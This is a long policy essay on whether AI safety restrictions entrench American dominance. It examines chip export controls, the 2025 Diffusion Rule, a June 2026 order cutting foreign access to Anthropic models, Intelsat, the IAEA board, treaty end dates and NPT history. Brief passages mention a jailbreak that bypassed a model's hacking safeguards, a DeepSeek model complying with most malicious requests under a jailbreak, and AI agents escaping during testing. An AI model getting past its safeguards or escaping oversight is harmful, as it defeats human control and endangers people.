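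State media in a country that wants American chips have an interest in making this charge. But Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, expressed a similar distrust on his personal blog. He fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI and everyone else is left with weak systems. He thinks frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and writes, "I don’t trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

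Groups of developing countries have made the complaint in more general terms, without denying that AI could be dangerous. In their Havana declaration of September 2023, the Group of 77 (a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries) and China rejected "technological monopolies and other unfair practices" and said that states dominant in information technology should not use it to contain the development of others. In a milder statement in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance that reduces risks, meets the needs of all countries and has the United Nations at its centre.

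Some writers base the charge on experience with nuclear technology. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) compares American AI policy to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted its oversight. Pakistan later faced American sanctions over its nuclear programme, and Ahmad concludes that the expertise had only ever been leased. Indian officials made a related complaint when they called the nuclear treaty "nuclear apartheid". Ahmad also quotes the 2025 American AI Action Plan, which says the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

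Global Times and Liu mostly accuse companies of protecting their position, while Ahmad accuses the American government of protecting its power. A policy can serve one of these interests and damage the other.

### Kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) is the best-known account of how leading countries can use rules to hold others back. Its title comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who wrote in 1841 that a country at the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

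Chang argues that today's rich countries industrialised with the help of policies they now discourage. Around 1820, Britain charged average tariffs of 45–55% on manufactured imports, and it moved to free trade only after its industries led the world. American tariffs on manufactured goods averaged 40–50% in 1875. Yet in the late 20th century, rich countries used the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO to press poorer ones to cut tariffs and subsidies. Income per person in developing countries grew by about 3% a year from 1960 to 1980, but only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades, when many of them followed this advice.

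The economic historian Douglas Irwin objects that Chang studied only countries that succeeded. Others may have used the same policies and stayed poor, so the history does not prove that tariffs made Britain or the United States rich. Chang accepts that some advisers sincerely believe their own countries grew rich through free trade, but says their advice does as much harm as advice given in bad faith.

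In AI, the ladder is the freedom to train models without permission. The leading developers reached the frontier without a licence, using as much compute as they could afford. If governments introduced licences now, those developers would keep their models, staff and customers, while a newcomer in India would need permission to train a comparable model.

Critics could make the same point about data. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, now suggests a law against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry replies that many AI companies use distillation. Anthropic's complaint, however, is specifically about developers who use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions.

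The comparison with tariffs fails because British cotton mills could ruin foreign weavers but could not cause a global catastrophe. If a frontier model could cause one, nobody has a right to train it just because the leaders trained theirs first. Chang's argument is still a good reason to make the leaders stop too, or to compensate the countries that give up the chance to catch up.

### Chip controls since October 2022

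On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, improve military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It did not present the controls as a way to prevent AI accidents.

The American government was also open about wanting to lead. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Earlier policy had aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead. The chip controls are therefore good evidence that Washington wanted to preserve its dominance, but they do little to show that it used safety as a pretext, because it stated both its military reasons and its desire for a lead.

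Chinese critics also object to the military reasons. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, says in remarks published by East View Press that some Americans overstretch national security to justify containment. The rules do cover much civilian work, since they restrict chips by performance and hospitals may want the same chips as armies. American officials answer that they cannot trust Chinese companies to keep chips from the armed forces.

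Later decisions are harder to explain on security grounds. In April 2025, Washington began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules. By August it had agreed to license those sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for 25%. Taking a share of the revenue does not make the chips less useful to an army, and a government set on containing China above all else would not have let it buy better ones. These deals therefore fit a commercial motive better than either security or containment.

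The controls have also not kept China's models far behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 while Washington was extending controls to mid-tier chips. Most other estimates of the lead are higher, but still under a year. Anthropic concludes instead that the controls work but have loopholes. It cites federal charges that three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

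### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other American policy to dividing the whole world into those who could train at the frontier and those who could not. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
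- Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap, and approved companies could buy more.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none.

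The largest AI supercomputers soon had more than 100,000 chips, so a middle-tier country's whole cap would have covered about half of one. Without special approval, India could not have bought enough American chips to compete, though the rule did not forbid it from training a frontier model. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The stated reasons again combined security and leadership. Officials wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to protect model weights from theft. The White House also said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The caps gave other governments a reason to accept American security standards and cloud companies.

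Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the rule's middle tier. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The American government thus accepted part of the excluded states' complaint, but it kept the controls on China.

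### The order of June 2026

The main events of the June 2026 cut-off took less than a month:

- On 2 June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put them in 15 countries, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Japan, France and South Korea among them.
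- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model for the general public with safeguards against hacking. The next day, someone published a way of getting around the safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.
- On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.
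- On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.
- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited export laws, one of which is meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners from every country, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers that breadth unprecedented.

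Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave the likely reason. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

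Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. He kept the power to reimpose them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use that word for a safety problem, so his use of it made a national aim sound like a technical one.

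The European Commission accepted that such models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that measures against them should not discriminate against partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, repeated the EU's answer to the Diffusion Rule almost word for word. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) also reports that she concluded Europe needed "technological sovereignty". Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics.

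Americans objected too. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government, and Rep. Liccardo's office, in a letter to Lutnick, described the order as a significant new use of export powers.

The order is poor evidence that safety rules protect American companies. It shut down an American company's best products within days of their release and gave Europeans a reason to buy elsewhere. Washington also had OpenAI limit its next model to approved partners, which suggests a real worry about hacking. But the order strongly supports Ahmad's complaint about dependence. It showed that the American government could cut off its allies along with its rivals without giving a reason, and that it considered nationality a reasonable test of who was dangerous.

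### Safety and leadership in one document

Anthropic's *2028*, published a month before the cut-off, describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and all the leading laboratories are in the United States. In the other, the two countries are about level.

The paper defends the lead on safety grounds. If Chinese developers are close behind, American and Chinese companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A long lead would remove some of that pressure and give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly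 malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The race model gives this argument some support, since a team that is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and nothing in the paper would require American companies to do that. It recommends tightening chip controls, acting against distillation, and promoting American AI exports, the last of which has little to do with preventing accidents. In the paper's preferred future, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy" and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

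Anthropic also wants safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Castillo and Chan, says the question for Beijing is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its compute. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as a religious creed and not considering evidence against them.

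Other companies have profited from fear of China, using it to call for more spending and speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI invoked the Chinese threat when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Both won large defence contracts in the same period. This shows that talk of a race with China can serve a company's interests, but it is weak evidence about the motives of people who want to slow the race.

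### Why a mixed motive does not settle the matter

A warning can be true even if some of its supporters profit from it. In the 1980s, the chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on them when it expected to sell the substitutes.

Many people who warn about AI have no American lead to protect. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. So the Chinese and American governments disagree more about who should accept limits than about whether the danger exists.

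Some proposals would limit the leaders as well. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would end frontier training everywhere, including the United States. A commentary on Anthropic's safety arguments from Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes another proposal, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would pause together, subject to verification. American companies have the most to lose from a pause, so the charge that safety arguments protect their dominance fits such a proposal poorly.

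These replies support the warning more than any particular rule. Even if frontier training is very dangerous, a licence that only American companies can get could be a bad response. Motives also matter more when outsiders cannot check the facts. A developer may be the only one that knows what its unreleased model can do, and in June 2026 other governments had to guess why they had lost access. They cannot verify Lutnick's or Amodei's motives, but they can examine the rules that each proposes.

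### Five tests of sincerity

A government or company that really wants to reduce a shared danger should be willing to accept costs itself. That suggests five tests that an excluded state could apply to a rule:

- **Does it bind its authors?** A leader that gives up something valuable is more believable than one that asks only others to do so.
- **Is it no wider than the risk?** Restrictions that do nothing to reduce the danger probably have another purpose.
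- **Do states with no lead to protect support it?** They have less to gain from a false alarm.
- **Does it compensate the excluded?** A leader that wants only safety has no reason to keep all the benefits too.
- **Can someone review it?** An independent body should be able to end the rule if the danger turns out to be smaller than its authors thought.

The agreement on CFCs, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, passes all five. Rich countries had to cut production first, and poorer ones had ten more years. The limits applied to listed chemicals, every UN member eventually joined, a fund helped poorer countries to switch, and expert panels regularly reviewed the evidence. The AI cases do much worse, apart from the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which nobody has adopted:

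| Case | Binds its authors? | No wider than the risk? | Support from states with no lead? | Compensation? | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | No | Doubtful: they cover civilian as well as military uses | Limited: Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment, but both are American allies | None for China | By the American government |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No limit on American training | No: it capped chips for friendly countries too | The EU objected | Larger quotas for those that met American conditions | Public comments, but Washington decided |
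| June 2026 order | Only by accident, when Anthropic cut off everyone | No: it covered all foreigners | The EU objected | None announced | Licence applications and American courts |
| Anthropic's *2028* | No | No: it includes promotion of American exports | Untested | Access to American AI for partners | None proposed |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, unless it grants exceptions | Disputed: it would also stop useful models | Untested | Chips and existing models for members | Yes, but the United States and China could block changes |

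A safety argument that fails the first test may still be sincere. An American official may believe that the main danger is a Chinese army with better AI, and a rule against that danger would apply only to China. But such a rule protects the United States rather than everyone, so Brazil has little reason to accept it as a safety measure.

The June order does worst on the second test. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a French one, so a ban on foreigners would have left much of the danger in place while cutting off hospitals and power companies in allied countries. The order does better on duration, since it ended after 18 days, on conditions that mostly concerned security, whereas the chip controls have lasted more than four years.

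Anthropic did better on the first test later in 2026. Its September plan called for limits on American developers, and it later promised its 14-day wait. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, but more than *2028* asked of any American company. The September plan still combined a slowdown with chip controls meant to keep China behind, so Beijing could fairly accept the slowdown as evidence of sincerity and reject the chip controls.

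An agreement that licensed only three states to do frontier training would start with a legitimacy problem, because those states would keep a right they denied to everyone else. They could partly make up for this by limiting the pace of their own training, sharing the resulting models, and letting outsiders decide when a licence should end. If they refused all three measures, an excluded state could reasonably take that as a sign that the agreement was meant to protect their lead.

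## The compromise view: few states train, many decide

An excluded state may object more to having no say in the ban on training than to the ban itself. Some proposals therefore set the number of organisations that train frontier models separately from the number of governments that decide what those organisations may do. For example, three sites might carry out all frontier training within limits agreed by 40 governments, which could also order the sites to stop.

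Most of the safety case still holds under this change, because the risk of an accident, the opportunities for theft and the ease of inspection depend mainly on how many organisations train frontier models. Olson's argument about small groups is the exception, because it concerns how many parties must agree, and 40 governments would have 780 pairwise relationships to manage. The complaints about legitimacy depend mostly on who decides. Brazil, for example, would still have no frontier laboratory, but it would have a vote on how much risk American laboratories could impose on Brazilians.

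### Dividing the work

The wider body would set limits, such as a ceiling on training compute or a test that every model must pass. It would also grant and withdraw licences, order a halt in an emergency, and decide how other countries could use the finished models. The training sites would hire the researchers, run the chips and guard the weights.

Some designs, such as MAGIC, already partly separate these roles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee development above a compute threshold. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A state's influence would then depend on having an institute in the network, and most countries don't have one.

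The wider body could start with a few states. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might set up a system first and expand it later, partly because a group that can go ahead alone has more leverage over states that hold out. States left out at the start would depend on what the founders had promised them.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

The founders of Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite network, made such a promise. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. But President Kennedy's government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system only for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set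 up a global system with other nations.

In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members provided the capital and paid to use the satellites. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it, while an international committee made the main decisions.

Each member's votes on the committee depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

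But the United States could not make 14 kinds of important decision alone:

- It needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary.
- If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply the votes, so Europe could not block a decision forever.

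In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

Developing countries took no part in the 1964 negotiations. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country. European governments accepted American control for the time being because the interim agreements required a second negotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then.

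### How the American share was cut

The second negotiation began in 1969 and produced permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and set up an assembly in which each country had one vote. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for creating separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out.

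By then the United States had achieved most of its aims, having given up later influence in exchange for control of the first decisions. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The United States had also used its early control to choose geostationary satellites so that poorer countries could use them. These satellites stay above one point on the Earth and need only simple ground stations.

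### What Intelsat offers an AI project

Intelsat shows that a country with a large lead may share control when it gains something by doing so. Forethought thinks American allies would have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because of their place in the chip supply chain. An agreement might also be easier to reach because even a small share of the benefits could be very valuable.

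Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns the model into a proposal with draft treaty text. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The proposal mainly aims to give the project a monopoly on AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States could win any simple-majority vote alone, so the protection against dictatorship would depend heavily on which decisions required a larger majority.

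The timing seriously weakens the comparison. The American share of Intelsat's votes did not fall below half until nine years after the interim agreements. If an AI project built AGI within its first nine years, the leader would have made the most important decisions, such as whom the system obeyed, before anyone diluted its control. European governments could also expect the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas the American share of new AI compute has been growing. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to promise to give up future influence if its dominance is increasing.

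Security is another problem. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. Doing the same in an AI project would spread the capability the agreement was meant to contain. A reader commenting on an online forum's copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspects that a multilateral project could not prevent this, and that the problem might rule the idea out. Forethought suggests giving a few founders full access and everyone else less. That would protect the technology better, but it would bring back two classes of member.

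Intelsat also never had to stop its strongest member from doing something dangerous. Its members voted on budgets and launches for a shared business, and their armed forces built separate satellites. It is therefore better evidence that states can share ownership of a technology than that they can share the power to halt it.

### How the IAEA fills its Board

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has a job closer to policing. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, include it among five security agreements with lessons for AI. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, and the agency's statute provides two ways to join:

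- **Designation.** Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. It then adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions that has none of the ten. This usually produces 13 members.
- **Election.** The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each region has a quota, such as five seats for Latin America and at least four for Africa.

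Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has one vote, and none has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to three, although Russia and China voted against.

The designated seats are meant to follow changes in technology, but choosing the most advanced state is partly a political decision. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the stronger nuclear industry but an apartheid government. The Board's size has been harder to change. Member states approved an expansion to 43 seats in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

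Middle powers might gain most from a similar board for AI. The United States and China would take two of the ten seats for advanced states, and the other eight would go to countries well behind them, perhaps including South Korea, France, Britain and Canada. Regional elections would add countries with no notable models.

But the IAEA's Board mainly supervises states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and the Board cannot limit their arsenals. Under the compromise for AI, states without frontier models would have to restrain the states that have them. The IAEA shows that leading states and others can share a board, but it gives little reason to think that the leading states would obey the board's decisions.

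### Treaties that end

Time limits are another way to make exclusion more acceptable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a cap on training compute might end. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap when met, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He surveyed eight earlier arrangements and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover withdrawal by a state that wants to leave before that point.

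| Agreement | Planned duration | Departures and endings |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then until two years after a member gave notice | Japan gave notice, which ended it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
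| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | No end date | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | 15 years, with five-year extensions | The two sides replaced it with later treaties |
| Paris Agreement on climate | No end date | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | None |

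Finke wants a relaxation condition above all to track the real danger. He also considers whether states could verify it, how much freedom it would leave them, and whether similar conditions have worked before. Each of the main candidates has a drawback:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not the danger had passed. Developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing for a burst of training.
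- A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because systems that are safe under the cap might not be safe above it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately.
- A council of experts could judge whether safety research and society's defences had improved enough. This would track the danger more closely, but governments might disagree with the council and resent being bound by its judgement.
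- Members could raise the cap once a single global project had taken over frontier training. But if the project needed a particular state, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends applying the cap from the start and choosing the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. If the parties still could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

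A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If an outsider began to build one, a member would be free to respond before the outsider finished. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

### What an end date changes for excluded states

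An end date lowers the cost of exclusion. Suppose exclusion costs a country 1% of its income each year, and the country discounts future losses at 4% a year. Permanent exclusion would cost it the equivalent of 25% of one year's income, while five years of exclusion would cost about 4.5%. If the country needed another five years to catch up, the total would still be only about 8%.

The country could also sign without settling the argument about how dangerous AI is. If it thought the danger was exaggerated, it would be bound for only five years rather than permanently. The licensed states would have to ask for an extension, so they would have a reason to share their models and keep their promises in the meantime.

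A time limit might also help persuade China to join. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI development that puts it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. China would give up less under a temporary agreement, so a weaker threat might be enough.

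These advantages depend on how far the licensed developers advance before the end date. If they trained at full speed for five years while everyone else waited, an excluded state might regain its freedom to train only when it could no longer catch up. The gap would probably grow more slowly under a cap that bound everyone. The end date is therefore worth much more to an excluded state if the agreement also limits the licensed developers.

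Who votes on renewal also matters. Finke assumes that NATO members and China would sign, so India and Brazil might have no vote at first, although he expects the signatories to press others to join. He suggests that if unanimity seemed unlikely, a chosen subset of signatories could approve the next phase. If that subset were the licensed states, they could extend their own privilege. Letting every member refuse an extension would prevent this, but it would also let a government that wanted to resume the race end the limits. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide on renewal in 1995, and they made the treaty permanent.

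### Whether the leaders would accept being outvoted

A powerful state can leave an agreement that no longer suits it. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorist and rogue-state missiles. A government that saw AI as vital to its defence could give the same reason for leaving after it lost a vote. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the American government as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race in AI. A government with that goal is unlikely to let 40 others decide how fast it develops AI.

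In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, each country has a reason to accept limits that also bind its main rival, but that does not give either one a reason to let a state barred from training, such as Indonesia, vote on those limits. To get a vote, Indonesia would need to offer something in return, such as help enforcing the ban on training elsewhere.

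The voting rule could make the loss of control easier to accept. Under a double majority, for example, any change to the compute cap would need the support of most states that train and most states that don't. The states that train could then block a tighter cap, and the others could block a looser one. The others' veto would have little effect if the cap began well above what the states that train planned to use. It would matter more if the cap began close to current practice, because the states that train would soon need the others' consent to go further.

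### Halting a training run in time

A large body may also act too slowly in an emergency. The IAEA's Board meets about five times a year. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the Board did not report the country to the Security Council until February 2006. A dangerous training run could finish in months, and AI agents that escaped during testing could do harm much sooner.

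To address this, the body could make training easier to stop than to restart. A few members could order a temporary halt, and the full membership would then decide whether to continue it. Suppose there are 20 members, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly calling for a halt during a given run. The chance of a needless halt would be 64% if any one member could impose it, but about 8% if three had to agree. In a real emergency, if each member had a 50% chance of recognising the danger, at least three would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

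However, governments would not judge independently, and some would act in bad faith. Three states with a grievance could halt training until they received money or chips. Any halt would therefore have to lapse within days unless the full membership confirmed it.

### Voting without seeing the model

Governments can vote sensibly only if they know what they are voting about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers outsiders able, now or soon, to verify the amount and allocation of compute, among other things. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether a developer had stayed under a cap, but would learn little from them about whether its model could help to make a biological weapon.

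Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that verifiable, independently audited limits can cover deployment as well as development. Their proposal is a current version of the compromise's technical half. How much it helped a state that does no training would depend on who received the audits and what they could do with them. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could give the United States and China more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. But that evidence would not help a country like Indonesia unless the two governments shared it.

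Sharing everything would give away the leading laboratories' technology. The body could instead employ inspectors who see the sensitive details and report only their conclusions. Member states would have to trust those inspectors, which would be easier if many of the inspectors came from countries that train no frontier models.

Members would also need a way to enforce a decision to stop. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. With 20 members, AI chips could be set to run only while at least 18 supplied their keys, so any three could stop them. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and without one he expects concern for reputation to be states' main reason to comply. Without the keys, an order to stop training at a site in Texas would take effect only if the American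 government chose to enforce it.

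## Did the nuclear treaty's two classes of state drive proliferation?

Any agreement that licenses a few states has to survive the reaction of the rest. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gives five members a privileged status, has faced that reaction since 1970. Critics of a closed AI club often say that this inequality drove excluded states to seek nuclear weapons. Supporters answer that only nine states have them today. In 1963 President Kennedy foresaw 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s (Bressler 2021, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*).

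Critics claim that second-class status gave governments a motive to build nuclear weapons. They also claim that it made governments less willing to help stop those that did. A government could resent the treaty for decades and oppose tougher inspections without ever building a bomb. The history of individual weapons programmes is the best evidence on motives, while disputes among the treaty's members show more about cooperation.

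### What each class of state promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Because the date is fixed, no other state can qualify, regardless of what weapons it builds or how responsibly it behaves.

Four articles contain most of the bargain:

- **Article II:** the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. A related article requires them to accept inspections by the IAEA.
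- **Article IV:** every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that have it should help the rest.
- **Article VI:** all members will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.
- **Article X:** a member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The article also called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last.

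The nuclear states' duties are much vaguer than everyone else's. *Evaluating the NPT* (Ford, 2014) traces this to the negotiations. Some governments wanted to link their promise to forgo nuclear weapons to disarmament by the nuclear powers. American and Soviet negotiators, who led the drafting, refused because they feared the link would block progress on both. They and others also rejected proposals to oblige states to share nuclear materials and information. Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

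Until the treaty was made permanent in 1995, the members barred from having nuclear weapons could threaten not to renew it. The 1995 conference also declared that certain steps towards disarmament were important, and some governments say they accepted permanence in return for faster disarmament. Ford, who dealt with the treaty as an American diplomat, replies that the declaration added almost nothing in law.

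Most excluded states did not sound resentful at the 1995 treaty conference. Potter (2010), who attended as an adviser to Kyrgyzstan's delegation, recalls in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that more than a hundred governments spoke in the first week, nearly all of them about how the treaty benefited their own country. Some mentioned reduced arms racing in their region. For a state with no bomb and no plans for one, a promise that also bound its neighbours could matter more than equal status with the United States.

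### Three explanations for a weapons programme

Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three models of proliferation. In the security model, states build the bomb to counter foreign threats, especially from nuclear-armed rivals. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for it because it helps their budgets, careers or election prospects. In the norms model, either building the bomb or choosing not to can symbolize a country's modernity and identity.

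Resentment of second-class status fits best in the norms model, but norms can also support the treaty. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose research Potter summarises, found that the proportion of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They partly credit a 1961 United Nations resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for an agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries that became independent after the resolution saw having no nuclear weapons as part of being a good citizen of the world, which would have given non-nuclear status some prestige.

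Sagan warns that motives are hard to establish. Leaders have an interest in saying they acted for national security, and scholars who know that a state built the bomb tend to work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. The same caution applies when a leader blames an unfair treaty.

### India in 1974

India's nuclear work began before the treaty existed. China tested a bomb in October 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought an Indian arsenal would cost too much, with estimates from $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Commission, promised 50 bombs for less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. Shastri eventually let the scientists prepare for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped the preparations, and when he died in 1971, the scientists resumed lobbying.

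In 1968 India decided not to sign the treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded its device. The explosion came ten years after China's first nuclear test, which is slow for a response to an urgent threat, particularly since American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years. Sagan therefore prefers a domestic explanation. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi consulted only a small circle of advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

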